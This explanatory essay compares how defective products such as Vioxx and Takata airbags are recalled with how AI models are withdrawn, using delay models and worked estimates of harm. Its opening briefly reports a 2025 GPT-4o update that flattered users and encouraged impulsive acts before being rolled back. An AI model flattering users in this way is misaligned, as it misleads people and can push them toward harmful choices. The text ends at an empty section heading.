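# Recalling defective drugs, vehicles and medical devices compared with withdrawing AI models

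## How a recall works and where the time goes

Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx for more than five years before withdrawing it in 2004 because of heart attacks and strokes. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. Within days the company began restoring the earlier version because the new one flattered users and encouraged impulsive acts, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

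Vioxx was in pharmacies and medicine cabinets, while GPT-4o ran on servers that OpenAI controlled. This difference explains how fast each company could act once it had decided to, but not the years before Merck's decision. OpenAI had also needed only two days to roll the update out, so a fair comparison has to count the people using a product as well as the days until someone removes it.

### Recall, withdrawal and rollback

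A recall, in the broad sense that covers drugs, cars and software, is an action to fix, replace or take back a product that users already have. A withdrawal ends the supply of a product or access to it. A rollback replaces a new version of software or of an AI model with the earlier one. Legal usage is narrower and varies by type of product.

The US rules for drugs and medical devices are the most confusing. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, defines a recall as a firm's removal or correction of a marketed product that breaks the law badly enough for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to take legal action. A correction can be a repair, a new label or the monitoring of patients, so a recalled heart implant may stay in the patient's chest. The FDA grades recalls by hazard, with class I for a reasonable probability of serious harm or death. A "market withdrawal" is a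 removal or correction for a minor violation or none. Separate device rules in the eCFR don't require makers to report market withdrawals.

Researchers who study drug safety use "withdrawal" to mean nearly the opposite. In *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2015) call a drug withdrawn when its maker pulls it voluntarily or a regulator revokes its licence. All 95 drugs in their study were linked to deaths. Ending sales this way does not by itself remove the tablets patients have at home.

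A car can be recalled without returning to a workshop. According to *Vehicle Recalls*, published by the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a recall follows when the agency or the manufacturer finds an unreasonable safety risk or a breach of a minimum standard. The manufacturer must then repair or replace the vehicle, refund the owner or, in rare cases, buy the vehicle back. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, has long objected to the term "recall" for defects that his company fixes with an over-the-air update, which is new software sent wirelessly. To sort out such disputes, Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024) reviewed some 500 documents and interviewed 25 practitioners for *What Is (and Isn’t) a Product Recall?*, and concluded that a software update can be a recall if it fixes a safety defect or a breach of the rules.

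They also conclude that the term applies to goods, not services. A staff member of the US consumer product regulator told them that a service, by its nature, cannot be recalled. The term therefore fits chatbots awkwardly in American usage, since their users never receive a product they could send back.

*Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines both recall and withdrawal for AI systems. A recall is any measure that aims to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use after the provider has made it available to "deployers". A withdrawal is any measure that aims to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Switching off a model for existing customers would therefore be a recall, because it disables use, while turning away new customers would be a withdrawal. The Act's "deployers" do not include people who use a system for personal, non-professional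 purposes, so the definition of recall fits a hospital using a diagnostic system better than a teenager using a chatbot.

People usually say that a company has "withdrawn" a model when it switches the model off. For a model that runs on the company's own servers, "withdrawn" is a more natural word than "recalled", because ending access to the model also ends its use.

### Three delays

A harmful product keeps doing harm during three delays. The recognition delay runs from the first harm until someone able to act has good evidence that the product causes it. The decision delay runs from that evidence until the maker or a regulator decides to act. The remedy delay runs from that decision until the affected units are safe or out of use.

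Most research on recall timing covers the middle of the process, between the maker's first notice of a possible defect and the recall. Ni and Huang (2018), in *Discovery-to-Recall in the Automotive Industry*, studied how long large carmakers take to announce a recall after an initial report of a suspected fault. *The Recall Decision Exposed*, a data set of 2,120 American recalls by 27 carmakers from 2009 to 2018, compares the date the firm became aware of a defect with the date it decided to recall. Both measures leave out the time before the maker notices a problem, when the product may already be causing injuries that nobody has connected with it.

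Those early injuries are hard to date because most of them look ordinary. People who take no medicine also have heart attacks and liver failure, so a single case doesn't reveal its cause. Investigators have to check whether users suffer more of them than the background rate, which is how often the injury or illness occurs among people who do not use the product. They can identify the probable first case in old records only after someone has established an excess.

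In *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) studied every drug they could find that had left a market over side effects. They searched the medical literature for the earliest report of the reaction that led to each withdrawal. For drugs launched after 1960, the median time from launch to the first report was four years, and the median time from that report to the first withdrawal in any country was three years. The first injuries probably happened earlier than these reports suggest, since a report is published after the injury it describes and doctors leave many reactions unreported.

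The same study found that drugs whose side effects came to light sooner were not withdrawn any faster after that, which suggests that better detection alone will not solve the problem. Reported deaths did not reliably speed up withdrawal either. Of 81 drugs launched after 1950 in the earlier study by Onakpoya and colleagues, 31 were withdrawn within a year of the first reported death, but 38 stayed on sale for more than two years after it.

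Not all of that time was decision delay. A first report is seldom good evidence, and in 71% of the 462 withdrawals the best evidence available was still only case reports. Decision delay can be hard to separate from time spent waiting for good evidence, because experts who disagree about whether the evidence is good will also disagree about when it became good. The painkiller metamizole is an example. Its first recorded death was in 1952, and the first countries to withdraw it, Norway and Sweden, did so in 1974. Sweden allowed it back in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999.

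NHTSA aims to finish a preliminary evaluation of a suspected vehicle defect in 120 days and the more thorough engineering analysis in a year. In a sample of investigations from 2018 and 2019, auditors found that the two stages took an average of 617 and 1,001 days, according to Insurance Journal's *Report Says NHTSA Fails to Meet Internal Timelines in Defect Probes* (2023). A case that went through both stages at that pace would take nearly four and a half years. NHTSA's deputy head replied that the agency does not wait for an investigation to close before it holds a manufacturer to account, so the length of an investigation is only a rough guide to the delay before a recall.

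The maker usually decides whether to recall a product. Astvansh and colleagues report that NHTSA classed 21% of the 25,450 recalls it supervised between 1966 and 2021 as "influenced" by the agency. The FDA influenced or ordered about a third of one percent of the recalls it supervised between 2002 and 2020. So the company making the decision is often also the one that sees complaints first and pays for the recall.

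The last stretch, the remedy delay, depends on the users as well. A carmaker has 60 days after notifying NHTSA to write to owners, and then the owners have to turn up. Regulators track this with the completion rate, the share of recalled units that the maker has repaired, replaced or otherwise accounted for. In NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) the calculation is

completion rate = vehicles remedied ÷ (vehicles recalled − vehicles exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unavailable) × 100.

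Vehicles that a dealer inspected and found in order count as remedied. Scrapped cars drop out of the denominator, so the completion rate can rise without any repairs. By this measure, major manufacturers had remedied 61% of the vehicles they recalled between 2010 and 2022 by the fifth quarter of the repair campaign. Completion was roughly 80% when owners heard within 60 days that a repair was available, but around 50% when they had to wait a year. NHTSA suspects that owners who find no parts at the dealer get frustrated or lose interest, though it has no data to prove this. The figures come from the manufacturers, and the agency cannot check them.

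### A simple model of the harm

The delays matter because people are using the product while they run. Exposure is the number of people using the defective product multiplied by how long they use it, and a rough estimate of the damage follows from it:

total harm = users × harm rate per user per unit of time × effective delay + a tail for units that nobody ever fixes.

The effective delay is the recognition delay, the decision delay and part of the remedy delay added together. If repairs proceed at a steady pace, on average half of the units are still defective during the campaign, so half of the remedy delay is included.

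In a hypothetical recall, a product has 1 million users and causes one injury per 100,000 users a month, or 10 injuries a month. It takes 24 months to recognise the harm, 6 to decide on a recall and 12 to repair every unit. If repairs proceed at a steady rate, the repair period causes as many injuries as 6 months without repairs, so the total is 10 × (24 + 6 + 6) = 360 injuries. A hypothetical AI model on its developer's servers, with the same injury rate but 100 million users, would also cause about 360 injuries if the developer stopped it after 11 days.

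| Invented figures | Repaired product | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 million | 100 million |
| Injuries per month | 10 | 1,000 |
| Effective delay | 36 months | 11 days |
| Injuries in total | 360 | about 367 |

The model does as much damage in eleven days as the product does in three years. Of the product's 360 injuries, 240 happen before the defect is recognized. Even if the maker could repair every unit overnight, it would prevent only 60.

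Chance and poor reporting alone can delay recognition of a defect by 24 months. Suppose a product has a million users and the injury it causes has a background rate of 20 per 100,000 people a month. Users would then suffer about 200 such injuries a month even without the defect. That number would typically vary by about 14 (the square root of 200), so 10 extra injuries would be too few to stand out in a single month. Over several months, the extra cases add up faster than the random variation. They reach twice the size of that variation, a common rough threshold for taking a pattern seriously, after 8 months if every injury is reported. If only one in three is reported, it takes 24 months, and if one in ten, 80 months.

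A larger user base makes the pattern visible sooner. With the same reporting, the model with 100 million users would also have to cause 240 injuries before the pattern stood out, but that would take only about a week. Delay after that point does more harm when there are more users. Each further day would mean 33 more injuries with the model, compared with one every three days with the product. This assumes that somebody is collecting reports and knows the background rate. If people who are already unwell are more likely to use the product, comparing users with non-users will be misleading, however many users there are.

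The tail is zero in the example because every unit gets repaired. If a quarter of the owners never got the repair, their 250,000 units would keep causing 2.5 injuries a month after the campaign ended. Over ten more years that would add 300 injuries, almost as many as occurred before the campaign ended.

The model is crude because it treats all injuries as equal and the harm rate as constant, although some drugs do damage that appears only after years of use.

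### Hosted and open-weight models

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers called parameters or weights. A hosted model runs on servers that its developer or a cloud partner controls. Users send text to those servers and get back only the answer, so the developer can end all use by no longer answering requests. This resembles what the FDA calls a "stock recovery", the removal of goods that never left the firm's direct control, except that the public is already using a hosted model.

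The developer can also restrict a model without shutting it down. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) list blocking particular users, limiting how much the model produces per hour, filtering its outputs and prohibiting certain uses, with full shutdown as the last resort. They still expect companies to hesitate, because a shutdown costs money and damages their reputation, and competitors may carry on. Business customers may also depend on the model, so they want fallback arrangements in place beforehand. Control over servers shortens the remedy delay, but the decision delay can be as long as for any other product.

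Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware. The developer can withdraw the model in the sense of ending supply, by taking down the download page, but people keep the copies they already have. A carmaker can match its sales records against vehicle registrations and send letters, whereas the developer of an open-weight model may have no list of who holds a copy, and any holder can make more. O'Brien and colleagues therefore limit their proposals to models whose developers still control access, and regard such restrictions as largely unenforceable for openly released models. In terms of the formula, every downloaded copy may end up in the tail, and files do not wear out as cars do.

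## Vioxx, 1999 to 2004

Merck developed Vioxx (rofecoxib) to relieve arthritis pain without damaging the stomach. Older anti-inflammatory painkillers such as naproxen and ibuprofen block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 eases inflammation, while blocking COX-1 can lead to ulcers and bleeding. Vioxx mainly blocked COX-2. It relieved pain no better than the older drugs, so the argument for using it was that it was safer.

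The FDA approved Vioxx on 20 May 1999, after a six-month priority review. There was already a theoretical reason to think the drug might harm the heart. Heart attacks usually begin when platelets, the blood cells that form clots, clump together in a narrowed artery. Aspirin stops them clumping by disabling the enzyme COX-1. Vioxx did not disable COX-1, and it lowered the body's production of prostacyclin, which keeps platelets apart. Merck's scientists knew of the prostacyclin effect by April 1998, according to the epidemiologist Bruce Psaty's written statement for a Senate Finance Committee hearing, collected in *FDA, Merck and Vioxx* (2004).

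The trials that Merck submitted for approval were too small to show whether Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. In the six-week studies, 12 of 1,631 patients on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, against 1 of 412 on placebo. The rate was three times as high on Vioxx, but one more event in the placebo group would have halved that ratio. The FDA's reviewer wrote that only a larger database could answer the question. At this stage there was a suspicion but no good evidence, so the first year on the market counts as recognition delay.

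### VIGOR and the naproxen argument

The larger database came from VIGOR, a trial Merck started in January 1999. The investigators randomly assigned 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis to Vioxx or naproxen and followed them for eight months on average. The Vioxx group took 50 milligrams a day, at least twice the usual dose, so that any tendency to cause stomach bleeding would show.

The trial was a success on stomach safety. Patients on Vioxx had 2.1 serious stomach or gut events per 100 patient-years (one patient followed for one year is one patient-year), compared with 4.5 on naproxen. But they had more heart attacks, 0.74 per 100 patient-years compared with 0.15 on naproxen. Psaty calculated that 1,000 patients treated with Vioxx for a year would have 24 fewer gut events, about eight of them severe, and six more heart attacks than 1,000 treated with naproxen.

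Merck completed VIGOR in March 2000 and gave the FDA the findings in June. Merck's research chief, Edward Scolnick, wrote in an internal e-mail that the cardiovascular events "are clearly there" and stemmed from the way the drug worked. Merck later said the e-mail was his first impression, written the day the results arrived, according to California Healthline's *Merck Officials Explain Internal Documents Related To Safety Risks of Vioxx*.

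The *New England Journal of Medicine* published VIGOR that November. The article gave the stomach risk on Vioxx relative to naproxen, but the heart attack risk on naproxen relative to Vioxx, which came to 0.2. Berman, in *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration*, calls this inversion peculiar and argues that it obscured a nearly fivefold increase in heart attack risk on Vioxx.

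The wording fitted Merck's explanation that naproxen had protected the heart. The idea had some basis, because naproxen stops platelets from clumping, though only temporarily and incompletely. VIGOR could not test it, because every patient in the trial took either Vioxx or naproxen. The fivefold gap in heart attacks could mean that Vioxx raised the risk, that naproxen lowered it, or some of both. A placebo group would have shown how many heart attacks such patients have without either drug. Sandra Kweder, deputy director of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, told the senators that the trial had no placebo group because people with rheumatoid arthritis would have suffered without pain relief and left the study.

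To explain the whole 4.9-fold difference in heart attacks between Vioxx and naproxen, naproxen would have had to prevent about 80% of heart attacks. Merck's own scientists had assumed in 1996 that aspirin prevents 25 to 30%. Even if naproxen had prevented 30%, Vioxx would still have multiplied the risk by about 3.4 (4.9 × 0.7).

A better reason for the FDA to hesitate was that VIGOR had tested a dose of 50 milligrams, while most users took 12.5 or 25. Kweder described the agency's evidence on lower doses in the Senate Finance Committee's *FDA, Merck, and Vioxx* (2005), the printed record of the same hearing. Two placebo-controlled trials of Vioxx for preventing Alzheimer's disease in elderly patients showed no sign of extra heart risk. In a three-month comparison with naproxen in about 6,000 people with osteoarthritis, there were very few cardiovascular events. Gurkirpal Singh, a Stanford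 specialist and former Merck consultant, was less reassured by the Alzheimer's trials, because patients on Vioxx died at almost twice the rate of those on placebo.

The FDA and Merck changed the label on 11 April 2002, 22 months after the VIGOR results reached the agency. Kweder conceded that such a change normally takes several months at most. The new text described the heart attacks under "Precautions", which is less prominent than "Warnings", and advised against long-term use of 50 milligrams. During those 22 months Merck had kept promoting the drug, and in September 2001 the FDA's advertising division called one of the company's claims of a favourable cardiovascular profile "simply incomprehensible".

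For a warning about the high dose, most of those 22 months were decision delay, because the core of the new label was the VIGOR result, which the FDA had held since June 2000. David Graham, a drug safety scientist at the FDA, testified that doctors prescribed the high dose as often after the warning as before it.

### APPROVe and the withdrawal

Merck withdrew Vioxx after APPROVe, a trial testing whether the drug kept benign growths in the colon from coming back. In the trial, 1,287 patients took 25 milligrams of Vioxx a day and 1,299 took a placebo. The two groups' rates of cardiovascular events began to diverge after 18 months. Psaty reported 1.08 heart attacks or strokes per 100 patient-years on Vioxx and 0.48 on placebo, a ratio of 2.25. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 1.24 to 4.08. *Effects of Chronic Pain Medications on Cardiovascular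 Health* gives later published figures that include a wider range of cardiovascular events, with rates of 1.5 on Vioxx and 0.78 on placebo, a ratio of 1.92.

APPROVe removed both remaining doubts. The comparison group was not taking naproxen, so naproxen could not explain the difference, and participants on Vioxx took a dose that ordinary patients used.

The committee monitoring the trial's safety recommended stopping it. Merck called the FDA on 27 September 2004, met officials the next day and announced a worldwide withdrawal on 30 September, within a week of receiving the data. *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)* recounts that the company was still faxing Australian doctors on 7 September to reassure them about the drug's cardiovascular safety.

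The remedy delay was probably short as well. In Canada the authorities cleared the drug from wholesalers, pharmacies and doctors' offices, and asked patients to return leftover tablets for a refund, according to Sibbald (2004). Some patients will have ignored the request, but a person who takes a tablet every day runs out, and pharmacies were not supposed to refill prescriptions after 30 September. A defective car can stay in use much longer without being repaired.

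### When the evidence was good enough

How to classify the years between VIGOR and APPROVe depends on when there was good evidence of harm. Peter Jüni and his colleagues in Switzerland tried to date this in *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004) with a cumulative meta-analysis, which pools trials in the order their results became available and recalculates the combined risk after each one. By the end of 2000 the pooled trials included 20,742 patients and 52 heart attacks, and the risk of heart attack on Vioxx was 2.30 times that in the comparison groups (confidence interval 1.22 to 4.33). Another year of data changed the estimate only slightly, to 2.24.

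Jüni and colleagues also pooled 11 observational studies of naproxen. On average, naproxen users had 14% fewer heart attacks, far less than the 80% reduction required for Merck's explanation to hold. The researchers concluded that Vioxx should have been withdrawn several years earlier.

KFF Health News' *Problems With Vioxx Were Known Four Years Before Drug Was Withdrawn* reported that Merck called the analysis "not comprehensive or new" and said it had left out two important studies. Matthias Egger, one of Jüni's co-authors, said in Swissinfo's *Vioxx dangers were evident four years ago* that Merck and the regulators had the data and could have run the same analysis themselves.

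One weakness of the analysis is that much of its evidence came from comparisons with naproxen. In the trials that used a placebo, the relative risk was only 1.04, with a confidence interval (0.34 to 3.12) wide enough to include both no added risk and a tripled risk. A statistical test showed no clear difference between the types of comparison, but there were so few heart attacks that the test could easily have missed a difference.

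In 2009, Ross and colleagues pooled all the randomised placebo-controlled trials of Vioxx, some of which had earlier been unavailable to outsiders. They found a trend towards higher cardiovascular risk by December 2000. By June 2001 the trend had reached statistical significance, the conventional threshold at which chance alone would produce such a result one time in twenty. HealthDay's *Rofecoxib cardiovascular risk apparent in late 2000* notes that all the researchers had worked as consultants for people suing Merck. Merck called their methods unreliable and said APPROVe was the first placebo-controlled study in which it had seen a difference in risk, according to ABC News' *Vioxx Problems Known Years Before Recall*.

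Vioxx was on the American market for 64 months. Each date for "good evidence" divides them differently.

| Good evidence from | Recognition delay | Decision delay |
|---|---|---|
| June 2000: VIGOR reaches the FDA | 13 months | 51 months |
| End of 2000: pooled trials in Jüni and colleagues | 19 months | 45 months |
| June 2001: pooled placebo-controlled trials | 25 months | 39 months |
| September 2004: APPROVe, Merck's position | 64 months | about a week |

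June 2001 seems the fairest date for when the evidence against the drug as a whole became sufficient. By then there was little support for the idea that naproxen's protective effect explained the difference in heart attacks, and Merck held placebo data that also suggested harm. The placebo result was borderline, though, and a cautious regulator could have asked for more data. If that date is right, the whole period from the label change to the withdrawal was decision delay.

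Even on Merck's dating, part of the recognition delay was the company's choice, because it put off looking for evidence. Singh told the senators that Merck had announced a 30,000-patient study in November 2001 and apparently never started it. He also cited a press report of a slide, prepared for Merck executives, stating that there was "no compelling marketing need" for a cardiovascular trial. Kweder answered that heart attacks are hard to miss in any large trial, so the trials already running would be enough. One of them, APPROVe, did eventually show the risk, but it had been designed to count growths in the colon, and it took until 2004.

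### Why doctors' reports missed the heart attacks

An estimated 80 million people took Vioxx worldwide, yet the systems through which doctors report suspected side effects gave no early warning. These systems depend on a doctor suspecting the drug. A new medicine is an obvious suspect when a healthy 30-year-old has sudden liver failure, which is so unusual that the doctor looks for a cause, but age and high blood pressure are enough to explain a heart attack in a 74-year-old.

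By Psaty's figures, naproxen users in ordinary practice had about 1.16 heart attacks per 100 patient-years, so a doctor with 50 such patients would see one roughly every 21 months. If a drug doubled the risk, the doctor would see one about every 10 months, and nobody could tell that increase from chance. It is similarly hard to tell whether a chatbot caused a user's mental health crisis, because people who never use chatbots also have such crises. Psaty concluded that the FDA's reporting system, MedWatch, can only pick up effects that are rare, serious and unrelated to the illness the drug treats.

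Medical records can reveal a drug's risks even when nobody suspects the drug. Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, used the records of British general practitioners to see how soon the risk would have shown. They identified 3,218 Vioxx users who had a first heart attack, stroke or episode of heart failure between 1999 and 2004, and analysed these cases in two ways.

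The first analysis, a nested case–control study, matched the cases with 10,745 other Vioxx users of the same age, sex and medical practice who had not had such an event by that date. In the previous three months, 42% of the cases had received a Vioxx prescription, compared with 37% of the controls. After adjustment for other risk factors, current use was associated with an 18% higher risk than past use.

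The second, a case-crossover study, compared the three months before each patient's event with up to four earlier three-month periods for the same patient. Stable traits, such as sex or a family history of heart disease, therefore cancel out. The study found an 83% higher risk.

The researchers repeated both analyses with only the data available one, two, three, four and five years after the launch, to find how early each could have detected the risk. The case-crossover method detected it after two years, with a ratio of 3.94 (interval 1.88 to 8.25). The case–control method detected it after three years, with a ratio of 1.46 (1.18 to 1.81). Its estimate after two years was almost the same, 1.48, but it was based on fewer cases, so the interval extended below 1 and chance remained a possible explanation.

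The estimate of 3.94 is probably too high because, as Moslemzadeh and colleagues acknowledge, rising use of a drug inflates case-crossover estimates. Use rises fast in the first two years after a launch, so patients are more likely to be taking the drug in any later period than in any earlier one, whether or not they have a heart attack. A Danish study that they cite used a related design that corrects for such trends and found the signal after a year and a half, so the early detection looks sound.

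The other worry is hindsight, since the researchers knew which drug and which illness to examine. A system scanning thousands of combinations of drugs and illnesses would also raise false alarms. As a partial answer, Moslemzadeh and colleagues point to a search of seven European databases that did not start from a particular suspicion and detected the link with heart attacks four years before the voluntary reports did.

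By May 2001, two years after launch, the FDA had had VIGOR's results for nearly a year, so records would not have given the first warning of the heart risk. But they could have added evidence from ordinary patients, in a comparison that did not depend on naproxen, which VIGOR lacked. Over the full five years, the case–control analysis found much the same increase in risk at doses below 25 milligrams a day as at higher doses.

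### Counting the harm

*Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH* (Graham, 2004) gives the best-known estimates of the harm from Vioxx. Graham had spent nearly three years working with Kaiser Permanente, a health insurer and hospital group, to compare patients on Vioxx with patients on Celebrex, a rival COX-2 drug. The risk of a heart attack or sudden cardiac death was 3.7 times as high on high-dose Vioxx as on Celebrex, and 1.5 times as high on lower doses. He and his colleagues used these ratios to estimate nearly 28,000 excess cases in the United States.

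Graham called that figure extremely conservative. When he applied the risks seen in VIGOR and APPROVe instead, he got 88,000 to 139,000 excess cases, and he thought that 30 to 40% of those people had probably died. Estimates of this kind follow a simple pattern:

excess cases = patient-years of use × background rate × (relative risk − 1).

The last term accounts for much of the gap between his estimates, because raising the relative risk from 1.5 to 2 doubles the excess.

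Kweder objected that "these are not real deaths" but the output of a mathematical model based on assumptions. She added that the same proportion of patients had died in both arms of VIGOR, and that Vioxx was the only drug of its type with a clear benefit for the stomach. She also said the risk in the Kaiser study was similar for 25 milligrams of Vioxx and ordinary doses of naproxen and diclofenac, another common painkiller. Other FDA scientists questioned the study's design and statistical modelling when they reviewed a summary of it in August 2004.

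Her point about the alternatives is the strongest, because patients who gave up Vioxx would mostly have taken something else for their pain. The equal deaths in VIGOR prove little. The trial recorded about 16 more heart attacks on Vioxx than on naproxen, and if a quarter of heart attacks are fatal, as Psaty estimated, that would mean only about four extra deaths. Graham's lower figure may be too low because it compares Vioxx with Celebrex, which itself appears to raise cardiovascular risk, at least at higher doses.

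Any estimate of how many additional events Vioxx caused is uncertain, and some are plainly too high. Moslemzadeh and colleagues mention a possible 1.3 million worldwide, a figure that comes from multiplying the APPROVe trial's excess of 16 per 1,000 patients by all 80 million users. But patients in APPROVe took the drug daily for up to three years, while many of the 80 million took it for a few weeks.

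The harm from a month of delay is easier to estimate roughly. Psaty calculated that Vioxx would cause about six extra heart attacks or strokes a year per 1,000 patients with a fairly low initial risk. About two million people were taking it when Merck withdrew it, which gives around 1,000 extra events a month. The real number could be lower, because the excess in APPROVe appeared only after 18 months and many of these people had not taken the drug that long. But the trials had largely excluded people with heart disease, and 42% of actual Vioxx users in one study had a history of it, which pushes the number up.

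### How typical Vioxx was

Vioxx left the market five years and four months after its approval. A study of 462 withdrawals by Onakpoya and colleagues found a median of ten years for drugs launched after 1960 and later withdrawn over side effects. The withdrawal came just under four years after the first warning, the publication of VIGOR, which was close to the median wait of three years for drugs launched after 1960. The middle half of those waits ranged from zero to eight years, and the median wait for all 462 drugs was six years.

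These medians cover only drugs that were eventually withdrawn, and they understate the delays in recent decades. The last withdrawal in the study dates from 2013, so a drug launched in 2005 could appear only if it was withdrawn within eight years. Even so, the researchers found no consistent shortening of the wait between first report and withdrawal among drugs launched after 1960, although first reports were appearing sooner.

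The evidence against Vioxx was unusually strong. Randomised trials were the best evidence behind only 6% of the withdrawals. Most of the drugs were withdrawn on case reports alone, which can show that a drug causes a rare liver failure but not that it causes heart attacks. Reliance on case reports may be declining. They were the best evidence for 85% of the withdrawn drugs launched in the 1950s, but for only 35% of those launched from 2000 to 2008.

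Vioxx was also withdrawn from every country at once, which happened to only 43 of the 462 drugs. Another 179 were withdrawn in a single country and stayed on sale elsewhere. Withdrawals were rarest in Africa, where few countries have well-developed systems for monitoring drug safety, and drugs there usually stayed on sale longer after a first report than they did in Europe or North America.

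## Takata airbags, 2004 to the present

The Japanese supplier Takata made airbag inflators for 19 vehicle manufacturers, and some inflators explode when the airbag goes off. NHTSA's *Consumer Alert* of February 2026 reports 28 deaths and at least 400 reported injuries in the US, with more than 67 million airbags under recall. The first known rupture was in 2004, and repairs are still under way.

### A propellant that ages

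In a crash, an igniter sets fire to wafers of propellant inside a metal canister called the inflator, and their gas fills the airbag. Takata used ammonium nitrate as the propellant. Over the years, moisture seeps into the canister, and repeated heating and cooling changes the structure of the wafers. Degraded wafers burn too fast, the pressure bursts the canister, and metal fragments hit the people in the car. Orbital ATK's *Inflator Rupture Root Cause Summary Report*, which a coalition of carmakers commissioned, found that ruptures required long exposure to heat and moisture in an inflator without a drying agent.

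The danger grows unevenly after an airbag is sold. TK Global, Takata's successor company, says that moisture moves into the inflator in a "decade-scale" process, and that the propellant then changes slowly and burns differently once it passes a threshold.

No reporting system can detect injuries that have not happened yet. Suppose a supplier's part goes into a million new cars a year and becomes dangerous when it is ten years old. Even if drivers, dealers and police report every incident, they will have nothing to report until ten million cars contain the part. Evidence will then build up slowly, because an inflator can burst only in a crash that sets off the airbag. If one car in 200 has such a crash each year, and one aged inflator in 1,000 bursts when set off, the oldest million cars will produce 5,000 inflated airbags and five ruptures in a year.

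Tests of used parts can miss the fault too. In 2007 Takata tested about 42 inflators from cars on the road and found nothing wrong, according to *Takata Airbag Inflator Ruptures*, a 2015 timeline from the US House of Representatives. If one inflator in 100 had been ready to burst, there would have been about a two-in-three chance that a sample of 42 contained none of them.

The Takata fault was much easier to recognise than the heart attack risk from Vioxx. Airbags almost never cause shrapnel wounds unless they are defective, so nobody needed statistics to see that something had gone wrong in the first car. It was harder to work out how many other cars were at risk.

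### Eleven years of partial explanations

In May 2004, the driver's airbag inflator ruptured in a Honda Accord in Alabama. Takata received photographs of it in June 2005 and judged from them that the rupture was an anomaly, without physically testing any inflators. Frank Borris (2015), NHTSA's acting enforcement chief, wrote in *Supplemental Statement for the Record* that Honda and Takata told the agency the case was unrelated to any other. Inflators ruptured in four more Hondas in 2007 and 2008, and on 11 November 2008 Honda began its first recall, of 3,940 cars.

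| Recall | US vehicles | Suspected cause | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2008 | 3,940 | Workers mishandled propellant during six weeks in autumn 2000 | Two ruptures in other cars, one of them fatal |
| June 2009 | 440,000 | Faulty production at the same plant | A driver died in Virginia in December |
| February 2010 | 379,000 | One press made weak wafers in 2000 and 2001 | Honda had to look for bad inflators among spare parts |
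| April 2011 | 833,277 | The same production fault, in spare parts | Passenger airbags began to rupture |
| April and May 2013 | About 1.9 million, from five makers | A device for rejecting bad wafers was off or broken; damp storage in Mexico | Six ruptures in Florida and Puerto Rico |

Each explanation fitted the inflators that had already burst, until another rupture or a new finding showed it was too narrow. The explanations were believable because Takata's plants had made bad propellant. But according to NHTSA's *Fact Sheet* (2016), the propellant degrades with time even when it is made well. Badly made wafers probably failed sooner, so the first ruptures led investigators to particular batches and away from the slower fault shared by all the inflators without a drying agent.

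NHTSA accepted the explanation about the press. Its inquiry, which ran from November 2009 to May 2010, covered only whether Honda's first two recalls were broad and quick enough. The Senate Commerce Committee later criticised the agency for not investigating the airbags themselves until June 2014. By then Honda had enlarged or repeated its recall several times, which should have raised doubts about any new explanation that limited the defect to a small group of airbags.

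The June 2014 investigation followed six ruptures of passenger inflators, all in cars that had always been kept in the heat and humidity of Florida or Puerto Rico. Carmakers began replacing inflators in the most humid regions. That August, a driver's inflator burst in a Ford Mustang in North Carolina, outside those regions. In November, NHTSA demanded a national recall of driver's inflators, but Takata refused, saying the available information did not support one. In February 2015, the agency began fining the company $14,000 a day for not complying with its orders for information. On 18 May 2015, Takata acknowledged a defect in 17.6 million driver's inflators and 16.2 million passenger inflators nationwide.

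The trade publication CollisionWeek reported that NHTSA confirmed the root cause in May 2016 and added another 35 to 40 million inflators to the recall, to be phased in through 2019.

June 2014 is a reasonable date for when good evidence of the ageing fault became available. On that date, the recognition delay was ten years from the Alabama rupture, and the decision delay was the eleven months until the national recalls. An earlier date is also defensible, because by October 2012 Takata's own tests had pointed to ageing propellant and exposure to uncontrolled environmental conditions as possible causes.

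### The false test reports

Takata had also hidden evidence from its customers, the carmakers. In February 2017 the company pleaded guilty to wire fraud in a US federal court and agreed to pay $1 billion, most of it to carmakers. It admitted knowing since about 2000 that some of its ammonium nitrate inflators did not meet the carmakers' specifications and that some had ruptured in tests. It had sent the carmakers false reports. Prosecutors also charged three Takata executives.

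A carmaker that knew inflators had ruptured in tests around 2000 would have had much less reason to call the Alabama rupture an anomaly, even though those tests could not have shown how ten years in Florida would affect an inflator. For Honda and NHTSA, the years before the first recall were mostly recognition delay. Takata already knew that its inflators could burst, so at least part of its delay was decision delay.

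### The five-day deadline

US rules require a vehicle maker to report a safety defect to NHTSA within five working days of determining that the defect exists and affects safety, and then to notify owners. The five days don't start at the first injury or complaint, so a company that is still investigating, or that regards a rupture as an anomaly, can take years without missing the deadline. A federal court ruled in 1983 that the duty also applies once a maker should have determined that a defect exists, but the government has to prove this afterwards.

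The deadline starts late because, if it ran from the first complaint, makers would have to declare a defect before they knew whether the fault affected one car or many. For early warnings, NHTSA relies on makers' separate duty to report claims of deaths and injuries. That reporting also failed, because Honda left out 1,729 such claims, some of them involving Takata airbags. In January 2015, NHTSA fined Honda $70 million for these omissions and for failing to report certain warranty claims.

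Strict reporting shortens only part of the recall process. On 19 January 2018, the driver's airbag inflator allegedly ruptured when a Honda crashed. Honda learned of this on 21 March and told NHTSA two days later, under a special order covering ruptures. The recall came a year after that and covered about 1.1 million cars that had already had one Takata repair, according to CollisionWeek's *Honda Recalls 1.1 Million Vehicles with Airbags that Were Previously Replaced* (2019). The replacement inflators contained a drying agent but could still rupture.

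### Parts, then owners

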